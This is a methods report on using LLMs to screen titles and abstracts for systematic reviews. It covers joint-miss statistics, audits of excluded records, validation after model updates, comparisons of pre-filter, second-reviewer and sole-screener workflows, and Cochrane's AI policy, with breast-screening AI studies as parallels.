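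Arbitration can preserve the AI's contribution. A Turkish simulation by Seker and colleagues, summarised by Sossavi and colleagues, compared two ways of pairing one radiologist with AI. When a recall by either was final, the pair found 4.6 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 6.1% of women. In the other version, the AI flagged cases at a lower threshold and a second radiologist reread every flagged case. This version found 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 5.9%. A good adjudicator can therefore allow the use of a more lenient screener without increasing recalls. Warren and colleagues suggest letting cases with very high AI scores skip arbitration and go straight to recall.

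### Accepting agreed answers and checking the rest

A team can also use agreement between models to decide which records people need to see. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, accept a decision only when three models from different companies all give it, and leave the remaining records to people. The models can then exclude an eligible record only if all three reject it, as under OR, and include an ineligible one only if all three accept it, as under AND.

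In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' own review of 2,514 records, people first screened 471 to settle the criteria and test the models. The three models then agreed on 1,647 of the remaining 2,043, leaving 396 for people. The team calculates that this took 1,458 human decisions instead of 5,028, but they count two reviewers for the first 471 records when three had read them, so the true number was about 1,930.

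The models agreed on 402 of the 471 test records. Fifty of those 402 were eligible, and the models wrongly excluded one. Across these and the other 1,647 records on which they agreed, the models missed two of 237 eligible records. A single research assistant made the reference decisions for those 1,647, so any eligible record that this person also overlooked would not count as a miss.

Across six datasets, requiring full agreement among the models did significantly better than taking a majority vote. On the 471 test records, for example, sensitivity was 92% with a majority vote and 98% with full agreement. But the second figure leaves out the 69 records on which the models disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A fair comparison would include the human screeners' decisions on those records.

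Their safeguard can also miss low sensitivity. Under it, a team should abandon the method if, on the test records, agreement with human decisions falls below 0.8 on a chance-corrected scale (Krippendorff's alpha) or the F1 score, which balances precision and sensitivity, falls below 0.9. One of the six datasets passes both tests, with an alpha of 0.89 and an F1 score of 0.92, even though the models jointly excluded 15% of the eligible records on which they agreed. Perfect precision kept the F1 score high despite the low sensitivity. A team that cares most about missed studies should set a separate minimum for sensitivity.

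Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, show that checking only the disagreements between models can miss errors the models share. Two LLMs judged full texts for their review without seeing each other's answers. On 53 articles that one of the researchers had also judged, the models disagreed only twice, but both excluded the same four of the 38 eligible articles. A person who checked only the disagreements would have missed all four. Because the models had the full texts, missing details in the abstracts cannot explain these errors.

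Reviewing only the disagreements misses records that every model wrongly excluded, so people must also check some of the unanimous exclusions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* sent reviewers the low-confidence cases as well as the disagreements, which catches shared mistakes only if the models' confidence was low.

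## How much evidence a claim of perfect recall needs

If two screeners together find every eligible record in a test, their joint miss rate is probably low, but it need not be zero. The more eligible records the test contains, the lower that rate is likely to be. The thousands of ineligible records make no difference, because only eligible records can be missed.

### What zero misses can rule out

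Suppose a parallel pair misses a share *q* of eligible records, and a test contains *n* eligible records drawn at random. The pair finds each one with probability 1 − *q*, so

P(no joint miss) = (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A pair that misses 5% of eligible records would get a perfect score in 36% of tests with 20 eligible records, and in 77% of tests with five. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5% and solve for *q*:

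upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were above this limit, a perfect score would occur less than one time in 20. For all but the smallest tests, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Eligible records, all found | 95% upper limit on the miss rate | Sensitivity is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 54.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 95.0% |
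| 271 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Even finding all 271 eligible records in the Cochrane experiment would not quite be enough to support a claim of 99% sensitivity. The median review in that experiment had nine eligible records, and finding all nine is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 28%.

The table also gives the fewest eligible records a test needs to support the two usual sensitivity targets, which is 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. If the pair misses one record, the test needs 93 and 473. A pair needs to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. With a true sensitivity of 99%, it would find all 59 records only 55% of the time, and with 99.9% it would find all 299 only 74% of the time.

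If one record in 440 is eligible, a team would have to label about 26,000 randomly chosen records to find 59 eligible ones. To find 299, it would have to label about 132,000, more than all 23 Cochrane searches returned in total. Because this takes so much labelling, researchers usually test screeners on finished reviews, whose eligible studies are already listed.

### Pooled results and the best of many pairs

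The 271 eligible records come from 22 reviews, but the formula treats them as a random sample from one large population. The six largest reviews supply 145 of the records, while eight reviews have five or fewer each. Suppose a pair missed two of the four eligible studies in the review of hydration in palliative care and found everything else. Its pooled sensitivity would be 99.3%, enough to meet a 99% standard, even though it missed half the eligible studies in one review. The 23rd review had no eligible studies, and Sanghera and colleagues counted its sensitivity as 100%.

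A team starting a new review needs to know how often reviews have at least one miss, and for that question the sample size is 22 instead of 271. Even if none of 22 randomly chosen reviews had a miss, up to 12.7% of similar reviews, or about one in eight, could still have one.

Testing on a single review has the opposite problem of too few eligible records. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each had perfect recall in at least one review, but even finding all 70 eligible studies in the largest review would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 4.2%.

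A perfect score is even weaker evidence when the pair was chosen as the best of many tested on the same records. Suppose ten pairs each miss 10% of eligible records on average. On a test with 20 eligible records, each pair has a 12% chance of a perfect score. If their results are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the ten gets a perfect score, and a team that reports only that pair will report 100% sensitivity when the true figure is 90%.

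A standard correction, described by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of candidates. Sanghera and colleagues tried about 650 parallel pairs on their development set, and dividing by 650 raises the limit for a pair with no misses in 271 from 1.1% to 3.4%. That is probably too strict, because the perfect pairs seem to get their scores from GPT-3.5 alone, and the researchers tried only 36 combinations of model and prompt. Dividing by 36 gives a limit of 2.4%.

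The correction requires a fairly modest increase in sample size, since supporting a 1% limit for each of ten candidate pairs takes 528 eligible records instead of 299. But it works only if the researchers fixed the list of candidates before seeing any results. Otherwise, they should choose a pair using one set of records and test it once on another.

### Reference standards that cannot reveal a miss

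These calculations assume that the evaluator would notice a miss. This assumption fails if the screeners under test also helped decide which records count as eligible.

Suppose a search contains 20 eligible records. Two reviewers working in parallel find 18 of them. An LLM finds 17, including one of the two that the reviewers missed. If the reviewers' final list is the reference standard, their sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%. The LLM's sensitivity appears to be 89% (16 of 18) instead of 85%, and the eligible record that only the LLM found counts as a false positive. Any parallel combination that includes both reviewers also scores 100%, whatever the other screeners do.

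Sanghera and colleagues set the Cochrane authors' sensitivity at 100% for this reason, and they warn that the figure is probably inflated. The 97.5% sensitivity for two volunteers in the Cochrane Crowd trial is less circular, because the volunteers' answers did not affect the published reviews that served as the standard. But a study that the original team and both volunteers missed would still count as a correct exclusion.

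Breast screening shows roughly how large the effect can be, because some missed cancers are found later. In the London study of arbitration, the two human readers' sensitivity under OR was bound to be 100% for cancers found at the original screening, because the centres could find a cancer only if at least one of those readers had wanted to recall the woman. With later cancers included, the readers' sensitivity was 55.7%, although some of the later cancers may not have been visible at the first screening.

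Nobody follows up excluded abstracts in this way, but a different screener can search them again. *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* describes otto-SR, an LLM system that repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, while the original authors found 64. If the original authors could have found all 114, their sensitivity was at most 56%, but some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews. An earlier abstract, republished in infoDOCKET's *Automation of systematic reviews with large language models* (2025), estimates that the original authors had missed a median of two eligible studies per review. Studies that both otto-SR and the original authors missed remain uncounted.

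### From perfect recall to an estimated 92%

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested a voting rule, used it on a large search and then checked some of its exclusions. The search was for a review of computational methods for automating literature reviews, and it returned 42,981 records. They labelled 2,000 by hand, found 52 eligible and set aside 1,800 of the 2,000 for evaluation. Their published recall figures imply that about 47 of the eligible records were in this evaluation set.

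The rule uses two panels of model and prompt combinations. The first has the five with the best F2 scores, which give recall more weight than precision, and the second has ten chosen for high recall. A record goes forward if at least three of the five or at least four of the ten include it. On the evaluation split, the rule had 100% recall and 27.5% precision.

Finding all 47 eligible records rules out only miss rates above 6.2%. Zabaleta and Lin also chose the panels and the voting thresholds on those same records, looking for the most precise rule with perfect recall. The two thresholds alone allow 50 settings, and correcting for 50 candidates raises the upper limit on the miss rate to 13.7%.

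They then applied the rule to the other 40,981 records. It flagged 4,165, and a manual check found that 1,767 of these were eligible. To test the exclusions, they read a random 500 of the 36,816 records that the rule had rejected, and found two eligible ones. Their recall in use can be estimated in three steps:

1. Two in 500 is 0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05% to 1.44%.
2. Applied to all 36,816 exclusions, this gives about 147 missed records, and plausibly anywhere from 18 to 530.
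3. Recall is therefore about 1,767 / (1,767 + 147), or 92%, with a range from 77% to 99%.

The 0.4% that Zabaleta and Lin describe as a low false-negative rate is the elusion, the share of excluded records that are eligible. A reader could easily take it to mean a recall of 99.6%, but the rule missed about 8% of eligible records. The two figures differ so much because there were about 19 excluded records for every eligible one.

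High elusion can also occur with high recall. For *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a second reader rechecked 122 of 591 excluded papers and found seven eligible ones. The researchers estimated an elusion of 4.5%, over ten times the figure in SciLitBench. But they had included 1,522 papers and left only 469 exclusions unchecked, so they had probably missed about 21 papers, which gives a recall of 98.6%. Elusion is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many records were excluded and how many eligible ones were found.

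The 1,800 evaluation records may also have been unrepresentative of the rest of the search. Only 2.6% of the 2,000 hand-labelled records were eligible, compared with at least 4.3% of the others, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Either the 2,000 were not a random sample, or the people checking the flagged records judged them more leniently because the models had already picked them out. If the checkers were more lenient, the 1,767 would be too high by the original standard, and so would the estimate of recall.

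### How many exclusions to check

Checking the included records more carefully cannot replace an audit of the exclusions. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by imagining two collections whose included records are the same and have the same correct labels. In one collection every exclusion is right, and in the other every excluded record is eligible. Nobody could tell the collections apart by reading the included records. For a parallel pair, the audit must therefore sample the records that both screeners excluded.

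The necessary sample depends on how many misses the recall target allows. If a team has found *F* eligible records and wants to support a recall of *R*, it can have missed at most *F*(1 − *R*)/*R*, rounded down. Let *m* be one more than that number. If the team reads a random share *s* of the exclusions, each missed record escapes the sample with probability 1 − *s*, and all *m* escape with a probability of about (1 − *s*)^*m*. Setting this to 5% gives

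*s* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)

The table applies this formula to audits that find no eligible records. If an audit finds one, the team needs a larger sample.

| Eligible records found | Misses allowed for 95% recall | Exclusions to read for 95% | Misses allowed for 99% recall | Exclusions to read for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 95% |
| 20 | 1 | 78% | 0 | 95% |
| 100 | 5 | 39% | 1 | 78% |
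| 300 | 15 | 17% | 3 | 53% |
| 1,767 (SciLitBench) | 93 | 3% | 17 | 15% |

In a typical review, a team would have to reread most of the exclusions to support a claim of even 95% recall. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, the parallel pair found 18 eligible records and excluded 854. The team would have to reread 812 of the 854 without finding an eligible one, which is nearly a complete third screening.

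A smaller audit can still reveal a serious failure. If the team read 300 of the 854 exclusions, it would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of ten joint misses. If there were only two joint misses, as in the example, it would have a 42% chance of finding neither. In most single reviews, an audit is therefore better for detecting serious failures than for proving high recall, and evidence for a claim of 95% or 99% recall has to come from tests on many earlier reviews.

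Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, points out that a small sample may contain no missed documents and so suggest perfect recall, even when the screening missed some. If evaluators report only that estimate, they have an incentive to read fewer documents. Reporting an upper limit on missed documents as well removes this incentive, because a smaller sample gives a higher limit.

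Standard sample sizes are not a safe alternative. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation on the number 2399" in the search for documents relevant to lawsuits. A sample of that size estimates elusion with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the Cochrane data, where one record in 440 is eligible, even a pair that excluded everything would have an elusion of only 0.23%, so an estimate with a two-point margin is almost useless for judging recall.

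### How to run the audit

The team should decide on its combination rule, the sample size and the result it will accept before anyone reads the sample. It should then draw records at random from those that both the LLM and the human excluded, and have someone other than the original screener check them, as *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* did.

That person should not know the earlier verdicts. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) compares assessors who know or can guess the verdicts to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues. It argues that with such assessors, no one can put a limit on the error. The team should therefore mix in some records that the pair included, so that a record's presence in the sample does not reveal its verdict.

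Auditors miss eligible records too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that a team can allow for this by dividing the upper limit on the number of missed records by the auditor's minimum sensitivity. If the auditor recognises at least half of the eligible records in the sample, the limit doubles. A reviewer's average sensitivity would be too optimistic here, because two screeners have already missed the eligible records in the sample. Giving the auditor the full texts should help.

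If the screeners also give scores or confidence levels, the team can sample more heavily where misses are likely. *Anthropogenic Heat in Urban Climate Systems* (2026) audited 150 of the 2,343 records that an LLM had rejected, sampling a larger share of the medium-confidence rejections. Nine of the 150 looked relevant, but none were relevant at full text. The researchers still read all the remaining medium-confidence rejections, and the audit added 12 papers to the 568 they already had. They would have lost those 12 if they had assumed that no confirmed misses in the sample meant no misses at all.

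### Stopping rules with a recall guarantee

Teams that read a ranked list from the top face a similar problem, since they must decide when few enough eligible records remain unread to stop. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari cite a 2020 rule by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, under which the team stops once a statistical test supports a claim of a target recall at a chosen confidence level.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) studies stopping rules that use a separate random sample. The review team stops when it has found enough of the relevant documents in that sample to support its recall target. With a small sample, the team may have to find all of them, and the last few can be very far down the ranked list. A larger sample takes more work to label but lets the team stop before finding all of the sample's relevant documents, at a recall closer to the target.

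*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) surveys stopping rules of this kind and reports that most aim at a recall target. It proposes basing the choice to stop on the expected value of further reading for the decision that the review will inform. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, also drop the recall target and check whether the studies found so far are enough to support a conclusion. On reviews of diagnostic tests, their two methods greatly reduced the amount of reading, and in most cases the conclusions matched those drawn from all the evidence.

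This may suit a rapid review, since missing a few studies often leaves the conclusions unchanged. But agreement "in most cases" is much weaker than a recall guarantee, and it does not help a team that aims to list every eligible study.

### When to test again

An audit of exclusions applies to a particular list of decisions, so it remains valid if the model later changes. With a test on earlier reviews, the team predicts how a procedure will perform on new records. That prediction is reasonable only if the procedure and the records are similar enough to those in the test.

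A new model version needs a new test, even if its developer describes it as an improvement. Zabaleta and Lin note that companies can change the models they host in ways researchers can't fully see. They prefer models with downloadable weights, which a team can archive and run again. Even an unchanged model can give different answers when run twice, as GPT-5.4 did on 94 records in the gaze review, so the team should save the answers it used.

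Changing the prompt, the cut-off or the number of abstracts per prompt also requires a new test, since each can change sensitivity considerably. If a team finds a miss in an audit and changes the prompt because of it, it cannot use the same audit to support the new version. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari explain that the audit's labels have become part of the design, so the next claim needs a fresh sample.

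A new topic is harder because the team starts with no known eligible records. People can first screen a random sample of the search results, but 1,000 records may contain only two or three eligible ones. Even if the model finds all three, its true miss rate could still be as high as 63%. Earlier reviews on related topics provide more eligible records, but the model may have seen those reviews during training. Madeyski and colleagues therefore recommend test designs that guard against this leakage.

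They also ask researchers to publish all four counts of correct and incorrect decisions. Only seven of the 29 papers they examined did so, and another four gave enough information to reconstruct the counts. Without the number of eligible records, a reader cannot tell whether a reported recall of 100% means five out of five or 299 out of 299.

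## Choosing a role for the LLM: pre-filter, second reviewer or sole screener

As a pre-filter, an LLM screens first and passes only the records it includes to people. As a second reviewer, it screens every record alongside a person. As the sole screener, it replaces people at the abstract stage. With the same model, a review can miss very different numbers of eligible studies depending on the role, because the role determines whether a person also reads the records the model excludes.

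### One search, seven workflows

Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, 50 of them eligible. The comparison below assumes the following:

- A person finds 43 of the 50 eligible records, close to the average for one reviewer in the Cochrane Crowd trial, and wrongly includes 500 of the 9,950 ineligible ones.
- Two people miss one eligible record in common, as they would if their misses were independent, and share 250 false positives.
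- An LLM finds 45 eligible records and has 1,000 false positives, a sensitivity and a specificity of about 90%. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports 89% to 98% and 68% to 89% for AI screening of titles and abstracts, so the assumed model is slightly less lenient than those.
- The LLM and any one person miss two eligible records in common, about three times as many as under independence, and share 250 false positives. The correlation between their misses is close to that between the assistants and GPT-5.4 in the gaze review.
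- Two LLMs also miss two in common, which gives a correlation within the range for the LLM pairs in the Cochrane experiment. They share 600 false positives.
- One eligible record has such an uninformative abstract that every screener excludes it.

Each abstract takes a person 0.9 minutes. Two people read every full text, at seven minutes each.

| Workflow | Human decisions on abstracts | Eligible records missed | Full texts to read | Total reading time (hours) |
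|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10,000 | 7 | 543 | 277 |
| Two people in parallel | 20,000 | 1 | 799 | 486 |
| LLM pre-filter, then one person | 1,045 | 10 | 290 | 83 |
| LLM pre-filter, then two people in parallel | 2,090 | 5 | 395 | 124 |
| One person and an LLM in parallel | 10,000 | 2 | 1,298 | 453 |
| One LLM | 0 | 5 | 1,045 | 244 |
| Two LLMs in parallel | 0 | 2 | 1,448 | 338 |

The fourth row also assumes that the two people pass 350 of the LLM's false positives between them.

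The overlap assumptions greatly affect these results. With the same individual sensitivities, a person and an LLM in parallel could miss from zero to five eligible records. The pre-filter followed by one person would correspondingly miss from 12 down to seven, because the misses of the two workflows always add up to 12.

### As a pre-filter

The LLM reads all 10,000 records and people read only the 1,045 it includes. They can remove its false positives, but they never see the five eligible records among its 8,955 exclusions. The argument for accepting this has four premises:

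1. Most records are clearly ineligible, so removing them saves most of the work.
2. An LLM can remove them while losing few eligible records.
3. The people who read the rest will keep nearly all the eligible records that remain.
4. The review can tolerate the total loss.

In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 315 labelled abstracts from their own review of generative AI in computer science education. As a pre-filter, the model would have cut another 8,277 records to about 1,150 for people to screen.

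It is harder to show that the LLM misses few eligible records. Yamoah and colleagues' model missed three of 34 eligible records, a sample so small that the true miss rate could be as high as 24%.

How many of the remaining eligible records the team keeps depends on how many people read the LLM's includes. In the example, a single reviewer loses another five eligible records, which doubles the team's losses, while two reviewers in parallel lose none. The second reviewer would need only 16 more hours for the abstracts.

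How much this loss matters also depends on what the team would otherwise do. Two people screening in parallel without an LLM miss one eligible record, so adding the pre-filter means missing four more. But one person who reads everything misses seven and takes more than twice as long as the pre-filter followed by two people. Under these assumptions, the pre-filter is the better choice for a team that would have used one screener. This result depends on the LLM being more sensitive than the person. If it found only 40 of the 50 eligible records, the review would miss at least ten, however many people read the records it kept.

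### As a second reviewer

The person and the LLM both screen all 10,000 records, and a record stays in if either of them keeps it. The only relevant records lost are the two that both miss.

Adding an LLM to a single human screener is easy to justify, because the OR rule can't lower sensitivity if the person decides without seeing the LLM's answers and screens as carefully as before. In the example, misses fall from seven to two. *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) suggests this use for rapid reviews, where one person often screens the abstracts alone.

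To replace a second person, an LLM must recover at least as many of the first person's misses as the second person would have. In the example, the LLM recovers five of the seven and the second person recovers six, even though the LLM finds more eligible records overall (45 against 43). The team would therefore miss two studies instead of one. If the LLM and the first person both missed only the one record that nobody recognises, the two pairs would be equally sensitive. In the gaze review, one human-LLM pair had about as many joint misses as independence predicts, and another had twice as many.

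In breast screening, replacing one of two human readers with AI looks favourable. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used the records of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services to simulate replacing the second reader with Google's AI system. The new pairs detected 231 cancers that the two original readers had missed, and missed 40 that the original readers had detected. Most cancers in both groups were of higher-risk types. However, the counts seem to cover cancers that either reader flagged before arbitration, and in the London arbitration study, arbitrators rejected most of the AI's extra detections.

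Replacing the second person must also save time, and in the example it saves only about 34 hours. The team saves 150 hours of abstract screening, but the lenient LLM sends 499 more records to full text than the second person would have, which adds 116 hours. The break-even point is about 640 extra full texts. If the LLM had only 200 false positives, half of which the remaining person also included, total reading time would be about 300 hours instead of 453. A team with a lenient model could also adjudicate the records that only the model included, at the risk of losing some eligible ones.

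Kelly and colleagues found a similar shift of work. Human readings before arbitration fell by 46% and arbitrations rose by 60%. Counting each arbitration as five readings, they estimate that total reading time would fall by 32%.

### Without people at the abstract stage

In the example, two LLMs in parallel miss two eligible records, the same number as a person and an LLM, but the team needs 115 fewer hours. People see only the 1,448 records that go to full text. They can correct false positives there, but nobody checks the 8,552 records that both models exclude. If someone screens the 1,448 abstracts first to reduce the full-text reading, the LLMs become a pre-filter, and any eligible records that person excludes add to those the LLMs missed.

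The argument for this role depends on the joint-miss rate, which the team has to know in advance. To match the two people in the example, a pair can miss no more than 2% of eligible records. The pair would have to find every eligible record in a test that contains 149 of them to show this with 95% confidence.

Sciurti and colleagues tested a majority vote of three small models against the final lists of their three reviews, and the vote found all 80 included studies. With a cut-off of 50, it also correctly excluded between 67% and 91% of the other records. If the 80 studies are a fair sample of those in future reviews, this result rules out miss rates above 3.7% with 95% confidence.

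That condition is the weakest part of the argument. In the software engineering reviews that Huotala and colleagues tested, two recent models each missed about half of the included papers. If each LLM in the example missed 25 eligible records on a badly suited topic, the pair could miss all 25. A person paired with one LLM would still miss at most seven.

Human screeners also vary widely in sensitivity, as Waffenschmidt and colleagues found. A review team rarely measures its own members' sensitivity, so it may have better evidence about the LLMs than about the person it relies on as a safeguard.

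### When the model gives no usable answer

A model sometimes returns an error or text that the screening program cannot interpret, and the program still has to handle the record. Sanghera and colleagues treated such cases as "include", but other researchers have treated them as "exclude". Sciurti and colleagues asked their models for a score from 0 to 100 and recorded any invalid answer as 0, which excluded the record. Two of the three models gave invalid answers for 0.1% to 0.3% of records. Yamoah and colleagues' program looked for a 0 or a 1, then for words such as "include", and chose "exclude" if it found neither.

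When the LLM is a pre-filter, this default permanently excludes any record affected by a technical fault. At a failure rate of 0.3%, it would exclude 30 of the 10,000 records. If the failures were random, the team would lose an eligible record in only about one review in seven. But unusually long or oddly formatted abstracts could cause more failures, and some of those abstracts could come from the same journal or database.

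A person can avoid the risk by screening the 30 abstracts, which takes under half an hour. Sending all 30 to full text would take seven hours of reading, so "include" is a sensible default only when nobody is available to look at the abstracts. When the LLM is a second reviewer, a person has already judged each of these records, but a default of "exclude" still means that only one screener has judged them instead of two.

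In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, cases that the AI cannot process go back to two human readers, including mammograms with missing or additional views and those of women with breast implants. The published totals imply that 8,985 of 124,958 women, or 7%, would still need a second human reader, so a screening service would have to plan staffing for those readings.

Records without an abstract are a less obvious problem, because the model still gives a normal answer from the title alone. They made up 7% to 14% of the records in Sciurti and colleagues' three reviews. One person would need 11 to 21 hours to check the same share of 10,000 records.

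### Recalibration at 12 NHS sites

A carefully tested model can still behave differently once a team starts using it. After their simulation, Kelly and colleagues carried out a trial deployment at 12 London screening sites run by two services, between November 2023 and February 2024. The AI read 9,266 eligible cases without influencing anyone's care. They had set its recall threshold separately for each service, using mammograms from around 2016.

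They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's. After about two weeks, they found it was far above that range and raised the threshold.

| | AI recall rate, original threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall rate, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

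The change brought the first service to the target, but the second was still more than five points above the human rate. The old threshold no longer suited the cases, although the AI ranked them as well as before. Its area under the ROC curve, which measures ranking independently of any threshold, was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms.

Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the eight years between the two sets of mammograms, when the services introduced newer machines, human readers became more selective, and the mix of cases changed. There was already a warning sign in the earlier data, where the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

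The researchers could detect the problem quickly because it produced too many recalls. A loss of sensitivity would have been much harder to detect, because the deployment included only 73 cancers found at screening, and cancers that everyone missed would take months or years to appear.

An LLM that became too strict would be similarly hard to notice. Suppose a provider updates the model in the example and its sensitivity falls from 90% to 60%, with no change in false positives. It would include 1,030 records instead of 1,045, which nobody would find suspicious. If the LLM were a pre-filter or the sole screener, the team would need to rerun it on a fixed set of records with known answers to discover the fault. If a person were screening in parallel, the team would notice the fault without such a test, because the LLM would exclude at least 13 of the 43 eligible records that the person had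 kept, instead of three.

This is especially important for living reviews, which teams update as new studies appear, because the model may change between updates. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, use a living review as their training example and tell reviewers to ask whether a tool's performance can change over time.

### What Cochrane and its partners require

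The position statement by Flemyng and colleagues, published in November 2025, sets out the joint AI policy of four organisations that publish evidence reviews: Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Review authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity. They remain responsible for the result, must use AI with human oversight, and should plan its use in the protocol. If AI makes or suggests judgements, including decisions on eligibility, they must report the tool, its version and date, what they used it for, why that use was justified and the tool's limitations.

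The four organisations support RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of three guidance papers. Version 4, which appeared in March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026), sorts uses of AI into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, place any use of AI for screening under "requires validation within the review". According to the definition Cochrane reproduces, review authors may use the output if they have explicitly evaluated the tool's performance in that review and found it adequate, for example comparable to human performance. A separate category, "human verification required", typically means a person reads the entire output.

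The rules therefore don't require a person to read every record. In *Right tool, right job* (June 2026), Flemyng, Cochrane's head of editorial policy, explains that authors who meet the other expectations also meet the one on human oversight, which at its core is a conscious and justified decision to use AI. Flemyng and Lenkewitz's training example even allows the AI to make the screening decisions if it performs acceptably, the system flags disagreements, and people can audit every decision. This reading permits all three roles, although Cochrane still wants at least two people to make the final selection.

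The reporting rules have become more specific since the original statement. In the template that Flemyng published in June, authors are asked to describe any steps they took to review, verify or override the AI's output. The November template did not include this request. Cochrane has also added a subheading to its reviews for disclosing AI use.

A single review has few eligible records to test on, so authors will usually have to combine validation within the review with results from similar reviews. The position statement allows this.

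Flemyng also acknowledges that nobody has agreed on what counts as "good enough", so Cochrane's CESAR project, which tests AI tools in ongoing review updates, has had to choose its own limits. Gartlehner, in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describes a comparison of human-only, semi-automated and fully automated work in 10 to 15 updates. The team will stop using a screening tool if its measured sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. These limits come from a survey reported by Flemyng (2025) in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. Of the 92 respondents, a quarter expected sensitivity below 80% and a quarter expected it to be above 95%.

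A single human reviewer would fail this test, because the upper limit of the interval for one reviewer in the Cochrane Crowd trial was 91.2%. The test is easier to pass with little data, since a tool that found 44 of 50 eligible records would have an exact interval reaching 95.5% and could continue. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, October 2026) still described the tools' performance under real-world conditions as an open question.

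### How much human oversight?

Thomas and Hair want AI to be "a companion, not a replacement". One reason for strict oversight is that authors can hardly answer for excluding thousands of records that no person has read. Another is that if hundreds of review teams use the same LLM, a weakness in one topic or type of study could affect all of their reviews, whereas different teams screening by hand make different mistakes. Kelly and colleagues similarly worry that blind spots in breast screening AI could go unnoticed. Strict oversight also protects a team from relying too heavily on published tests, some of which come only from the tool's developer.

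The argument against human oversight is that it can make the result less accurate. If a person must approve everything the LLM includes, the team is using the AND rule, and in the example it finds 40 eligible records instead of the 45 that the LLM found alone. Giving a person the final decision also assumes that the person is the better judge. In Kelly and colleagues' retrospective data, the AI detected 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months and the first human reader detected 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. Delay is another drawback. Tahmasebi and colleagues point out that reviews take months or years, so some of the evidence in them can be out of date on publication.

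Much of this disagreement disappears once a team specifies which records people should check. Reading the records the LLM included spares the team unnecessary work, but the team can recover missed studies only by reading those it excluded. One person would need 128 hours to read all 8,552 records that the two LLMs excluded, and would recover at most one of the two missed studies, since no screener recognises the other. That is a lot of time for so little gain if the assumptions are right, but they may be wrong. If the LLMs had jointly missed 25 eligible records, the same person would probably recover most of them.

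An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen exclusions would take only 15 hours and would probably reveal a failure on that scale. The team could then have people screen the rest.
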